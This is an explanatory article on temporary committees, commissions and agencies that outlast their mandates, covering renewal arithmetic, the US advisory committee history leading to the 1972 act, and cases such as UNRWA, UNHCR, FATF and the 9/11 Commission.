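# Temporary organizations, task forces and advisory bodies that outlive their mandates

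## What a temporary body is and how it can outlast its mandate

A temporary organization is a group of people formed to complete an agreed task within a period set in advance. Governments form them as committees, commissions and task forces, and companies mostly form them as projects. Many close when they should, but others keep meeting decades after the end date in their founding documents because nobody bothers to close them, somebody benefits from keeping them, or the work still needs doing.

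### The terms, with an invented task force

Suppose a transport minister creates a Tunnel Fire Task Force on 1 March 2020, after a fire in a railway tunnel. She asks twelve engineers and fire officers to inspect the country's sixty rail tunnels and report which ones need new ventilation. She gives them the right to enter any tunnel and see any maintenance record, and she allows them two years. The task, the powers and the two years make up the mandate. The charter is the document that sets out the group's purpose, duties, costs and end date.

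In the United States, a federal advisory committee advises the government but has no power to make decisions. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each committee's charter to have thirteen entries, including the annual cost in dollars and staff years, the expected number of meetings, and the time the committee needs to carry out its purpose. The committee may not meet until an official has filed the charter.

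The task force ends on its expiry date, 1 March 2022, unless the minister acts. A decision she signs before then to extend it to March 2024 is a renewal. Other changes to the paperwork are not renewals. Under the American rules, amending a committee's charter does not renew the committee, so adding members or increasing the budget leaves the end date unchanged. Termination is the formal end, whether through expiry, an early decision by the minister, or completion of the task. If the ministry then opens a Tunnel Safety Office that takes over the group's staff, work or right of entry, that office is a successor body.

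Janowicz-Panjaitan, Bakker and Kenis (2009), in *Research on temporary organizations*, found three kinds of end point in the management literature: a moment in time, an event such as completion of the goals, and a state or condition. The encyclopedia article *Commissions, Government* gives two examples of an event: a boundary commission expires when it has made its determination, and a truce commission is finished when the parties conclude a peace treaty. Our minister could have written "until the members deliver their report" or "until every tunnel has working ventilation". Both wordings are looser than a date, because the members decide how fast they write and the ventilation depends on a budget they do not control. If she had only asked them to "advise on tunnel safety", no event could have completed the task.

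*Temporary Organizing* (Bakker, DeFillippi and colleagues, 2016) defines a temporary body as one whose creators set its time limits at the outset, and calls anything open-ended permanent. By this definition, a technical project with a fifteen-year schedule is temporary, while a standing committee that a new minister abolishes after eight months was permanent. Project researchers call the built-in ending "institutionalized termination". Because both words depend on what the creators intended, a temporary body can last a very long time and still be temporary on paper.

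### Date, task and need

A claim that a body has outlived its mandate can rest on any of three tests. The date test is whether the body's period has run out without a renewal, which a clerk can check in the file. The task test is whether the body has done what its creator told it to do, which means comparing its output with the charter. The need test is whether the problem still exists and whether somebody else already deals with it, and people with different stakes in the body will often disagree about this.

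Under the 2017 edition of the US *Federal Management Regulation*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency had to terminate a committee if it had accomplished its objectives, if its work had become obsolete through the passing of time or because another body had taken it over, if its cost was excessive in relation to its benefits, or if its two-year period had ended. The current version keeps the automatic two-year expiry and leaves the President or the agency head to determine whether a committee has fulfilled its purpose or stopped carrying it out. Obsolescence is no longer a separate ground. Need is now considered at renewal, when the agency head has to document that the committee is essential to the agency's business and that no other source in the government already has the information. In both versions, only the two-year expiry takes effect without an official having to judge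 the committee.

A body can fail one test and pass the others, as four versions of the tunnel story show.

| What happens to the Tunnel Fire Task Force | Date passed without renewal? | Task finished? | Need gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports on all sixty tunnels; the minister renews it in February 2022 to follow up the repairs | No | Yes, the first task | No |
| Members have inspected forty tunnels by 1 March 2022 and carry on without a renewal | Yes | No | No |
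| The state closes the whole railway in 2021, and the group works on towards its end date | No | No | Yes |
| It reports on all sixty tunnels, the railway closes, and the minister renews it anyway | No | Yes | Yes |

The renewal in the top row is lawful, so the task force has not passed its legal end date. Anyone who says it has outlived its mandate must mean its original task, and the minister who gave it a new task can reply that it has a new mandate and is working on it. Only the bottom row describes a body that most people would want closed, and a clerk who checked only the dates would find nothing wrong with it.

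Organizations commonly take on new tasks like the follow-up on repairs. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reviews theories of why international organizations persist, including a sociological account of "infinite goal succession", in which staff whose central task is over do not accept being obsolete and look for other work to justify the organization. A new purpose can also meet a real need rather than just preserve the organization, as in a case from *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018). West African states founded their economic community, ECOWAS, in 1975 to integrate their economies, but after fifteen years it had done little to free trade. In 1990, with that task unfinished, it turned to security and intervened in the Liberian civil war. According to Gray, its peacekeeping infrastructure is now widely regarded as the most effective in Africa.

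A body may also exist for a reason other than its stated need. According to *Commissions, Government*, governments use commissions to put off a decision, hand out appointments, or pacify a group for which they will do nothing more. If our minister created the task force mainly to get through a month of bad press, it stopped being useful to her long before the sixtieth inspection. It may still be useful to somebody after the last tunnel has closed if its seats have become rewards for retired officials. A body can therefore fail the need test, which covers only the problem in its charter, and still have defenders.

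### The forms that outlasting takes

Routine renewal is the best-documented way for a temporary body to outlast its mandate. American law lets a President or an agency renew an advisory committee for two years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. In September 2023 President Biden used a single order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Termination of advisory committees*, to continue thirty-seven committees until 30 September 2025. They ranged from the Committee for the Preservation of the White House to an advisory board on satellite navigation. Similar orders go back to January 1975. The 2023 order lists the committees and a new end date but gives no reasons for renewing each one. This doesn't prove that the renewals were habitual, since departments may have reviewed each committee beforehand, but readers can't tell from the order whether a committee was reviewed or simply copied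 from the previous list.

Converting a temporary body into a permanent one removes its end date. Parliament might pass a law turning the Tunnel Fire Task Force into a Tunnel Safety Board with the same people and no end date. The board could not fail the date test, and it would continue until someone acted to stop it, whereas the task force needed someone to act to keep it going. American statutory committees, which are advisory committees that a law requires, can also become open-ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that a committee whose founding law waives the usual termination rule may exist indefinitely, and only further legislation can end it. Conversion can be the right decision. *Commissions, Government* classes commissions that hear compensation claims as temporary if the claims come from a single episode and permanent if claims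 of that kind will recur indefinitely. If a minister set up a temporary body because the tunnel fire seemed to be a single episode, and three more fires followed, the temporary mandate was the wrong kind from the start.

A body can also end on time while its work continues under another name. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni followed 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 had ended by 2015. A successor replaced 61 of the 218, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed into other organizations. So in nearly half the cases (101), another organization could carry on at least part of the work. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. Most intergovernmental organizations never had a fixed term, so these data provide very little evidence on how well end dates work.

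Counting successors requires a rule for when a body is new, and international lawyers provide one. An organization that changes its name or headquarters, with only minor changes to its members or mandate, is still the same organization. If the changes are deeper, the old organization has ended and a successor has replaced it. The Union of American Republics therefore counts as the same organization after it became the Organization of American States in 1948, because it did not change significantly, while the United Nations counts as a successor to the League of Nations. By the same rule, if the twelve members of a temporary tunnel inspection body rename themselves the Tunnel Safety Group in March 2022 and continue their inspections, the original body has continued past its end date. An office with a wider remit and powers to order repairs would be a successor.

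Some bodies are never terminated but stop meeting, so they exist only on paper. Gray sorted international economic organizations since 1950 by how active they were. About 52 percent were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Nearly 38 percent were what she calls zombies, with open offices and semi-regular activity but little progress. About 10 percent were dead, meaning they still existed formally but never met. These were standing organizations with secretariats, so the percentages don't directly apply to task forces, but they show that a body's formal existence can be a poor guide to whether it is working.

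Researchers and officials classify inactive bodies differently. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as ended after more than ten years without activity, and 48 of the 218 endings she records are of this kind. The agency that oversees American advisory committees classes a statutory committee with no end date and no approved charter as "administratively inactive", according to the Congressional Research Service. Inactive bodies cost little, which is partly why they can remain in formal existence. They can also resume activity. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 after Libya refused to take over its presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

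A missed deadline is the most common way for a temporary body to outlast its mandate, and the easiest to excuse. If the members had inspected only forty of the sixty tunnels by 1 March 2022, either they were slow or the minister underestimated the job. Bakker and colleagues remark that temporary organizations can last for a significantly different time than the parties agreed at the start. The task and the need for it both remain, and the overrun should stop once the members deliver the report. The extension still deserves watching because it is also an opportunity to add new work, in which case the minister will be deciding on a larger mandate at the next expiry.

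### The hazard rate and the arithmetic of renewal

To compare bodies of different ages, researchers use the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body that has survived so far ends in the next period. Suppose a government creates a hundred task forces, and fifty close at their first expiry and twenty-five at their second. The number of closures halves, but the hazard rate stays the same, because half of the task forces still in existence close each time. If the hazard rate rises with age, older bodies are more likely to end in the next period than new ones, and if it falls, they are less likely to.

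For a body with an expiry date, a simple model links the hazard rate to the expected length of life. Let each term last T years, and let p be the chance of renewal each time a term runs out. The hazard rate per term is then 1 − p. Every body serves its first term. It serves a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so the average number of terms is 1 + p + p² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − p). Multiplying by the length of a term gives

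expected life = T / (1 − p).

With two-year terms the results are these:

| Chance of renewal each time (p) | Hazard rate per term | Expected life | Share that continue past year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 20 years | 35% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 100 years | 82% |

An official who refuses one renewal in ten and an official who refuses one in fifty would probably both say they usually approve renewals, but the second official's committees last five times as long on average. The averages also hide a wide spread. With two-year terms and a 90% chance of renewal each time, the average life is twenty years, yet about two thirds of the committees have closed by then, because a few very old ones raise the average. The effect of an expiry date therefore depends almost entirely on how often officials refuse renewal.

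The formula assumes that p is the same at every renewal, whatever the body's age, and that nobody closes a body in the middle of a term. Real committees may become harder to close as they gain staff and supporters, or easier as the original problem fades.

Differences between committees complicate these estimates even if no committee's chance of renewal changes. Take a hundred committees, fifty with a renewal chance of 0.5 and fifty with a chance of 0.98. The average chance at the first expiry is 0.74, which the formula turns into an expected life of under eight years. The true average is 52 years, because the two groups have expected lives of 4 and 100 years. The hazard rate for all the committees together falls from 26 percent at the first expiry to 18 percent at the second and 12 percent at the third. Someone who saw only those three figures might conclude that committees become entrenched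 with age, but the rate falls only because the easily closed ones tend to go first.

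## American advisory committees before 1972

Calculations about renewal depend on knowing when each committee began and when its term runs out. Before 1972 nobody in Washington knew this for the government as a whole. In *Statement of Elmer B. Staats* (Staats, 1970), the Comptroller General told a House subcommittee that he knew of no complete list of advisory groups, presidential or otherwise. Staats ran the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, so he was more likely than most to have seen such a list. By then Congress had been trying to control these groups for more than a century.

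### Limits on money

Presidents have appointed outside advisers since 1794, when George Washington sent commissioners to investigate the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt against a federal tax. Congress first tried to restrain such bodies by limiting their funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a law of 1842 barred payments to commissions and inquiries, apart from military courts, unless Congress had voted a special appropriation. In 1909 Congress prohibited spending on any commission, council or board not authorized by law, and barred departments from lending staff to such bodies.

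Government lawyers read the 1909 ban loosely. According to Staats, both his own office and the Attorney General held that a committee did not need its own statute if its task related to some function that Congress had authorized. Almost everything a department does meets that description, so the ban stopped very little. Presidents justified their own committees by their general authority to execute the laws.

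The Russell Amendment of 1944 cut off funds after one year for any government agency or instrumentality that Congress had not specifically authorized. An appropriation act for 1946 then let departments jointly fund committees of their own officials on matters of common interest. Congress tightened the rules on joint funding again in 1969, when several appropriation acts required its specific approval beforehand.

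All of these rules worked through public money, and a committee whose members pay their own way needs very little of it.

### Industry committees and the Justice Department's conditions

In the 1940s and 1950s, industries began to form their own committees to influence federal policy. Attorney General Francis Biddle responded in 1944 that departments, not industries, were responsible for forming any industry committees that advised them.

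The Bureau of the Budget, which was supposed to supervise other advisory committees, had its own business committees for decades. In 1942 small firms complained that government questionnaires were hindering the war effort, and Congress told the Bureau to coordinate the forms. Within a year the Bureau began setting up business committees to advise it, although the law had not provided for any. Senator Lee Metcalf described them at hearings that the Senate Committee on Government Operations published as *Advisory Committees* (1970). They covered banking, chemicals, meat packing, oil, railroads and other industries, and belonged to an Advisory Council on Federal Reports. Private groups paid for the council, which called itself the Bureau's official business consultant but considered itself responsible only to the business community.

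The council still had work in 1970, long after the war, because departments were still sending out questionnaires. Its members also had an interest in keeping the council going. When it met officials to discuss a proposed national inventory of industrial wastes, only industry representatives attended, with nobody from conservation or consumer groups. Metcalf said he did not infer any wrongdoing, but he objected that the Bureau gave one part of the public ready access and offered the others no chance to debate the same questions.

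In 1955 the Justice Department set five conditions for a valid advisory committee. A statute had to provide for the committee, or officials had to find it necessary for carrying out a statutory duty. The government had to set the agenda, and full-time officials had to call and chair the meetings. Someone had to keep complete minutes. The committee could only advise, and officials had to decide what to do with the advice. These conditions guarded against an industry running the department it advised, but they did not require an end date, so a committee could satisfy all five and continue indefinitely.

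In January 1957 Representative Dante Fascell introduced a bill to turn the five conditions into law. It would also have required the President to report to Congress every year on each committee's members and function, and on whether the committee followed the rules. The House passed a version of the bill that July, but the Senate took no formal action. Instead, a Senate committee pressed the Budget Bureau to review the matter, and in 1959 the Bureau issued standards as an administrative directive. These included most of the conditions but not the annual report, which would have given Congress a list of every committee.

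### Kennedy's two-year limit

In *Statement by the President Upon Announcing the Appointment of Consultants*, issued three weeks after he took office, Kennedy (1961) closed the Advisory Committee on Management Improvement, which dated from 1949 and had not functioned since 1952. He also named four consultants on government organization, who would give advice as individuals and would not hold regular meetings.

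On 26 February 1962, President Kennedy signed Executive Order 11007, which replaced the 1959 standards. The order kept most of the Justice Department's conditions and added an expiry date. A committee ended two years after its formation unless the head of the agency using it determined in writing that continuing it was in the public interest. The agency head could sign this determination only in the last sixty days of the term, and had to sign again every two years. The order also applied to existing committees. It treated those formed before 1 July 1960 as if they had started on that date, so they had to be renewed by 1 July 1962 or close.

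This is essentially the two-year rule that American agencies still follow, and it came ten years before Congress put the rule into law. It was a strong control on paper, but the text of the order, which the Senate Committee on Government Operations reprinted in full, had several gaps.

The order's two-year limit did not apply where a law already fixed a committee's duration. The order as a whole excluded committees whose purpose, composition and conduct Congress had specified, committees made up entirely of federal officials, and committees of state officials or of charities and similar groups. It covered committees that agencies formed or used, but not those that advised only the President.

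The renewal test was weak too. The official who decided whether a committee served the public interest had usually created it or benefited from its support. The order did not require the official to give reasons, publish the decision or send it to anyone.

The order required each agency to publish its committees, their members and their meeting dates every year, but it did not create a central list. An agency head could skip publication by finding it "unduly costly or impracticable". Copies of the published lists went to the Attorney General, which fits the order's stated aim of keeping committees within the antitrust and conflict-of-interest laws. Representative John Moss, who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, traced the order to his subcommittee's complaints about secret meetings, including those of a business council at the Department of Commerce. An antitrust lawyer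 could use the lists to see which companies were meeting, but nobody had the job of checking them against the two-year limit.

### Circular A-63 and the idle committees

On 2 March 1964 the Budget Bureau issued Circular A-63, which covered committees of officials from different departments. The Congressional Research Service describes the circular as a policy for advisory committees in general, but Staats treated it as a guide to interagency committees, and the circular's definition of a committee fits his reading. The circular told agencies how to set up, pay for and end such committees. It also required yearly status reports to the Bureau, which gave a central office regular information that the 1962 order had not provided.

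In 1965 GAO checked how this worked by surveying about 150 boards and committees that Congress or a President had created. It found that agencies generally managed them in line with the circular, but that the Bureau was slow to act on recommendations in the agencies' annual reports. GAO warned that these delays could keep unneeded committees in existence, and in May 1966 it asked the Bureau to reconsider four bodies.

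The Bureau agreed to abolish the Interdepartmental Committee on Narcotics. It left the Commission on International Rules of Judicial Procedure alone because its legal term was about to end anyway. It proposed nothing for the Marine Corps Memorial Commission because Congress had created that body and received its reports, a reason unrelated to whether the commission still had work to do.

The President's Council on Physical Fitness had not met since 1963, and its interagency advisory group had not met since April 1964, yet its staff carried on almost as an independent agency. The Bureau replied that most of the council's program was settled and needed less consultation, but that the public support such a body gave the program still had significant value. The council had stopped advising and now served only to lend prestige to a program the government wanted to keep. That prestige may have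 been worth something, but an advisory committee is meant to give advice, and the program's staff had an obvious reason to want the council's name.

Staats thought that even a committee with no staff and no expenses did some harm, because its continued existence confused both officials and the public. He considered committees that outlast their usefulness one of the system's more significant problems. But he told the subcommittee in March 1970 that a law was unnecessary for the time being. He thought Kennedy's order already imposed nearly all the controls in the 1957 bill. He did favor an annual public report to Congress on the committees' status and membership, which was close to what Fascell had proposed thirteen years earlier.

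### The House count of 1970

The subcommittee that heard Staats, chaired by Representative John Monagan, was the first in Congress to investigate advisory and interagency committees on this scale. GAO staff helped it collect information from the agencies, and it published its findings in December 1970 as *The Role and Effectiveness of Federal Advisory Committees*. The House Committee on Government Operations repeated the main figures when it recommended a law to the full House in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972).

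The subcommittee could only estimate the number of committees, because many agencies could not list their own. It put the total, including both advisory and interagency bodies, at at least 2,600 and possibly as many as 3,200. One agency, which the report does not name, first reported 383 advisory committees, then 420, and later 511. Even the Executive Office of the President could not list all the committees that were supposed to be advising the President.

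Other counts from the period were just as unreliable. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare told Moss in August 1968 that it had 432 public advisory committees, 198 of them at the National Institutes of Health, and two years later he heard that the total had passed 500. Nobody could tell how much of the increase came from new committees and how much from better counting. Staats gave two figures for the Department of Agriculture in the same testimony, first over 300 committees and later 287 (46 national and 241 regional and local).

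The subcommittee also asked when committees had last met. Of the 1,510 advisory committees that replied, at least 51, or about 3 percent, had not met for two years or more. Under Kennedy's order, a committee expired every two years unless an agency head signed a statement that continuing it was in the public interest. If the order covered an idle committee, then either an agency head had signed such a statement since its last meeting, or its term had run out and the agency still counted it as existing. The published figures do not separate these cases from committees that the order exempted. The true number of idle committees was probably higher, since an agency could not reply for a committee it had forgotten.

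Even when a committee legally expires on a set date, somebody has to notice that the date has passed and stop the meetings, travel payments and staff work. That person needs a list of committees with their starting dates and last renewals. Kennedy's order set end dates, but without a list an overlooked committee could continue past its date unnoticed. The 1909 ban could cut off a committee's money, but it set no date for doing so.

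A list would not have closed most of the committees, though. Up to 1,459 of the 1,510 had met within the previous two years, so officials were still convening them, and agency heads would presumably have renewed many of them even with a full list. Moss, a congressman who had spent years fighting the committees' secrecy, believed that the government could abolish the vast majority of those not required by law without any appreciable setback. The count neither confirms nor refutes his view, but it shows that nobody was in a position to check it.

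The subcommittee put the cost of more than 1,800 advisory bodies at about $75 million a year, or roughly $42,000 each. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), called the Budget Bureau until 1970, estimated that the proposed law would cost about $370,000 in its first year and under $300,000 a year after that. At the average cost, closing seven or eight committees would have covered the law's annual cost after the first year. More closures would probably have been needed, because the committees that were easiest to close were the idle ones, which cost the least. The House committee expected considerable savings but admitted that it could not estimate them.

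### OMB's case for a directive

Monagan's bill would have ended agency committees after two years unless renewed, much as Kennedy's order did. It would also have covered presidential and interagency committees and set up a secretariat at OMB to review every committee each year. OMB agreed with the bill's purpose but opposed the bill. In June 1971 Arnold Weber, an associate director, wrote that the executive branch could improve its management of committees without congressional action. He planned to combine the existing rules into a single directive, with stronger OMB review, better reporting and more public access to meetings and records. OMB would then evaluate the plan regularly and revise it based on experience.

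His successor, Frank Carlucci, gave the main reason in testimony that November. He said the number and variety of committees required "a more flexible approach". This is a reasonable argument. A panel of scientists that reviews grant applications every few months and a group of executives who comment on government forms pose different risks, and OMB could correct a bad rule in a directive much faster than Congress could amend a statute. OMB also said that it had already reduced interagency committees from 850 to 620 and advisory committees from 1,400 to 1,100.

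The figures are hard to reconcile with the subcommittee's.

| | House estimate, 1970 | OMB, before its cuts | OMB, after its cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committees | more than 1,800 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Interagency committees | about 900 | 850 | 620 |

The two starting figures for advisory committees differ by at least 400, more than the 300 that OMB said it had eliminated. The counts may have used different dates or definitions. Monagan asked OMB for a list of the closed committees, which would have settled the matter, and for an estimate of the savings. OMB did not respond.

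The House Committee on Government Operations responded to the argument for flexibility by recounting the executive branch's record. In March 1970 Dwight Ink, an assistant director, had said that a revised Circular A-63 would be out soon. Weber promised a directive in about three weeks, and Carlucci hoped to issue it within sixty days. No directive had appeared when the committee reported on 25 April 1972. The committee also recalled that the executive branch had responded to the 1957 bill by issuing standards and then an order, and that the government still had no complete inventory of advisory committees.

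The committee also objected that OMB, despite pressure from Congress, had assigned only one official to manage advisory committees and coordinate their use. The committee had no assurance that he would work on this full time. If all 2,600 bodies in the lower estimate had been on two-year terms, he would have had to check about five expiries every working day. The committee concluded that the government would need the law even if OMB finally produced its directive.

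GAO also moved some way towards the bill. In June 1971 it told the committee that the bill generally agreed with its views, though it suggested several wording changes. Moss, who had wanted controls for years, dissented for a different reason. He thought an office so close to the President should not supervise the advisers of independent regulatory commissions, and he wanted the Comptroller General to supervise them instead.

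The House passed the bill that became the U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972) by 357 votes to 9 on 9 May 1972, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 410*. On 5 June President Nixon issued an executive order that contained many of the bill's provisions, including oversight by the Office of Management and Budget. Congress still proceeded with the bill, which became law on 6 October.

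OMB had wrongly expected to do the job quickly by itself, but the law left it with OMB. Five years later, GAO's *Better Evaluations Needed to Weed Out Useless Federal Advisory Committees* (1977) at least gave an exact total of 1,267 committees at the end of 1975. It also reported that OMB "has not provided effective leadership and adequate guidance" to the agencies.

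## Temporary commissions and agencies since 1949: which were renewed and which closed

Governments have repeatedly voted in public to extend the UN's agency for Palestine refugees and its peacekeeping force in Lebanon, knowing when each term ran out. Inattention therefore can't explain their long lives, though it could keep an idle advisory committee alive in Washington before 1972, when nobody had a list of end dates. The founders of the two UN bodies expected them to last months or a year or two. The UN refugee agency, the US Commission on Civil Rights, a New York crime commission and an international task force on money laundering also began with short terms. American study commissions begin with similar limits, but the laws that create them usually require them to close soon after they deliver a report.

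### One year of relief for Palestine refugees

On 8 December 1949 the UN General Assembly created the United Nations Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East (UNRWA). It took over from a 1948 relief program that distributed supplies through the Red Cross and an American Quaker charity. The founding resolution, *Assistance to Palestine Refugees*, set end dates for the work but none for the agency. Direct relief had to stop by 31 December 1950 unless the Assembly decided otherwise at its next session. The budget for works projects, which planners hoped would replace rations with wages, ran only to 30 June 1951.

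The planners budgeted for a quick fall in need. They allowed $20.2 million for relief and $13.5 million for works in 1950, then $21.2 million for works and nothing for relief in the first half of 1951. The Assembly also told the agency to discuss with governments in the region what they would do once international aid stopped.

The plan failed within a year. On 2 December 1950, 29 days before relief was due to end, the UN General Assembly renewed it for the first time in *Assistance to Palestine Refugees* (1950). Member states acknowledged that governments had not contributed enough to carry out the program and that relief could not stop on time. They approved about $20 million for another year of relief from July 1951. They also asked for a larger sum, at least $30 million, for a new reintegration fund to settle refugees permanently and take them off relief.

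Seventy-five years later the agency runs schools, clinics and social services in Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, the West Bank and Gaza. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 151 to 10, with 14 abstentions, to extend the agency's mandate to 30 June 2029. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Assistance to Palestine refugees* (2025), justifies the extension on the grounds that the refugees have received neither the repatriation nor the compensation that the Assembly called for in 1948, and still need help with health, education and basic living costs.

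The other half of the need test is whether somebody else could do the work. Ian Martin, whom the UN Secretary-General appointed to assess the agency, recommended in June 2025 that it transfer responsibilities to the countries where the refugees live. A delegate from one of those countries objected in a December debate that the host countries already carried most of the burden (United Nations, 2025). Host governments have a financial as well as a humanitarian interest in renewal, since the agency pays for services they might otherwise have to provide.

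The United States and Israel voted against the renewal but could not stop it, because no state has a veto in the Assembly. Donors can still withhold money, since governments fund the agency mainly through voluntary contributions. In September 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that a $100 million deficit was preventing the agency from meeting its obligations, according to WAM's *Guterres urges urgent support to safeguard UNRWA services* (2026). The agency had already cut its service hours by 20 percent that January and reduced most Palestinian employees' salaries.

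*UNRWA may be permanently shut down amid growing deficit* (2026), an article in the pro-Israel outlet World Israel News, reports those cuts. It also relays an Israeli newspaper's claim that the agency's acting head had proposed handing its work in Gaza to the US-backed Board of Peace and its work in the West Bank to the Palestinian Authority. Neither the agency nor the board has confirmed the claim. If the transfer happened, the agency could lose most of its work in those territories years before its mandate expires.

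If the Assembly had let the mandate lapse in June 2026, the agency would have lost its legal authority while children were enrolled in its schools and patients were using its clinics. It is the largest provider of primary health care in Gaza. Even a member state that doubted the agency's value would have had to say who would treat those patients. The agency becomes harder to replace as it provides more services, whether or not it provides them well.

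The 2025 resolution also continues the much less active Conciliation Commission for Palestine, which the Assembly set up in 1948 to help settle the conflict, including the refugees' return or compensation. Member states noted with regret that the commission had found no way to make progress on this, then asked it to keep trying and to report by 1 September 2026. Since nobody depends on the commission for schooling, its survival looks more like habit, or reluctance to close a body associated with an unmet promise.

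### From short terms to no end date

The UN General Assembly set up the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) for three years from 1 January 1951 and promised to review by 1953 whether to continue it. The United States in particular wanted a small, temporary office. The most immediate work concerned Europeans uprooted by the Second World War and its aftermath.

The UN General Assembly renewed the mandate of its refugee agency, UNHCR, in five-year terms for about half a century as wars produced new refugees. In December 2003 it removed the time limit and decided that UNHCR should continue until the refugee problem is solved. Few governments expect that to happen, so the change made the agency permanent in practice.

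A majority of the UN General Assembly could have refused to renew UNHCR's mandate at any of the votes before 2003. If it had, refugees would still have had rights under the 1951 Refugee Convention, but no international office would have had the job of helping them use those rights. By 2003 governments weren't seriously considering closing UNHCR, so they learned little from the five-year vote. Ending the vote still removed a regular occasion for asking whether the office was doing too much, or the wrong things. Donors checked on its work more often, since UNHCR depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions.

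The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) went through the same change, although it began with a task it could finish. Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in Paris in July 1989 to study money laundering and recommend countermeasures. It issued forty recommendations in 1990 and, by the task test, could have closed then.

The members of the Financial Action Task Force had it check whether countries were applying its recommendations. They added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of September 2001, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. They renewed its mandate for fixed terms, the last of which covered 2012 to 2020. In April 2019 their ministers made the mandate open-ended.

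The governments that ran FATF also sought each renewal. The task force works by consensus, so a determined member could have held one up. If the mandate had lapsed, the recommendations would still have existed, but the members would have lost their joint system for inspecting one another and for naming countries with weak controls. The best argument for keeping FATF is that criminals adapt, so rules written for the drug money of 1989 need revision. The weaker part of its record is its widening scope, because each new subject gave the members another reason to continue and none had an obvious point of completion.

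### New York's temporary commission

In 1958 New York's legislature created a "temporary state commission of investigation" to look into organized crime and corruption. The law ran from 1 May 1958 to 30 April 1963, and the four commissioners' five-year terms ended with it. In April 1962 legislators extended the commission to 30 April 1965 and provided two-year terms for the commissioners' successors. But when the original terms ended, nobody had appointed successors or reappointed the four commissioners.

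The four carried on anyway, and a man facing jail because of the commission's proceedings challenged them. His lawyer argued that their terms had expired, so everything they had done since 30 April 1963 was void, including the acts on which the court had based its order to jail him.

The New York Supreme Court (1963) rejected the argument by distinguishing the commission's life from its members' terms. The legislature had extended the commission, so it still existed. Another state law required officers whose terms had expired to stay until somebody replaced them, to prevent a break in essential services. The judge said that this law covered both temporary and permanent officers.

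He also explained that without the 1962 extension, the commission and the commissioners' terms would have ended together, and the four commissioners would have had no legal footing to act the next day. The extension prevented this because it came before the commission expired.

The judge had no doubt that the commission was still temporary, and he quoted a dictionary definition of the word, "continuing for a time only". The legislature kept extending it until it closed in March 2011, almost 53 years after it began. Either house could have ended it much sooner by declining to extend it. Crime and corruption still existed in 1963 and in 2011, so legislators always had a reason to renew the commission. But knowing that these problems persisted did little to help them decide whether the state needed the commission in addition to its prosecutors and police.

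### Termination after a final report

By contrast, when the United States Congress creates a commission to study a problem or investigate an event, it ties the commission's end to its report. The Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022) identified 168 such commissions in laws passed between 1989 and 2020, and Straus (2025), in *Congressional Commissions*, put the total since 1989 at over 170.

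The Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, which Congress created in 2003, shows how the deadlines fit together:

1. Those with the power to appoint members had 60 days from the passing of the law to do so.
2. The commission had to meet within 30 days of the appointment of a majority of its members.
3. It had 15 months from that first meeting to submit its final report.
4. It ended 60 days after submitting the report.

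If everyone had used all the time allowed, the commission would have lasted about twenty months. But each deadline after the first ran from an earlier step, so any delay pushed back the later ones. The commission did not meet until May 2005 and reported in October 2007, nearly four years after the law passed.

Congress usually counts a commission's deadlines from earlier steps, such as the appointment of members, although a few laws set a calendar date for the report. A calendar date makes the end predictable, but late appointments then cut into the time for the work, and recruiting members and staff and finding an office can take six months or more. Deadlines that depend on earlier steps give members their full working time, but the public can't be sure when the commission will finish.

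A commission can use the sixty days after its report to present its findings and close its accounts. Its members can't use them to start a new investigation with an unlimited term, because the commission ends when the sixty days are over. However, the sixty days never begin if a commission never reports, and a small number of the laws set no deadline for a final report.

The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, known as the 9/11 Commission, had both a reporting deadline and a termination clause. Congress created it in November 2002 to report on the facts and causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to recommend ways of preventing others. The law gave the ten commissioners eighteen months, until late May 2004. As the deadline approached, they asked for more time. The Speaker of the House at first resisted, then agreed, and Congress extended the deadline by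 two months.

The commission published its report on 22 July 2004, presented its findings to Congress over the following weeks and closed on 21 August. When it closed, it lost its staff, public funding and power to compel testimony.

After the 9/11 Commission closed, all ten commissioners set up a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press the government to adopt their recommendations. In December 2005 they graded the government on 41 items, giving it five Fs, twelve Ds and a top grade of A-minus, awarded only once. The group closed at the end of that month. By then Congress had adopted some of the main proposals, including the creation of a Director of National Intelligence.

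The private group took over part of the commission's work but had no legal powers, so it was a successor only in a limited sense. Under the termination clause, the members could still continue, but they had to persuade donors to pay for the work, and officials could ignore their questions.

The 9/11 Commission's closure is good evidence that the clause can close an investigation even when its members want to follow it up. The list in Jacob Straus's *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) is much weaker evidence that the clause works in general. It counts only temporary bodies and leaves out those with continuing administrative work and no termination date, so a commission that Congress had made permanent could be missing. The list also records what laws required, not when each commission closed.

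Closing on time is also weak evidence that a commission was useful, since a commission may meet every deadline and leave the problem unsolved. Critics in the 2023 report complain that Congress creates commissions to avoid difficult decisions and then mostly ignores their recommendations.

### The same clause on the Commission on Civil Rights

Congress had used almost the same clause in the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which created the US Commission on Civil Rights to investigate denials of voting rights and review federal policy. The commission had two years to submit a final report and would cease to exist sixty days later. Congress extended its life in 1959, once the report was complete, and did so repeatedly after that.

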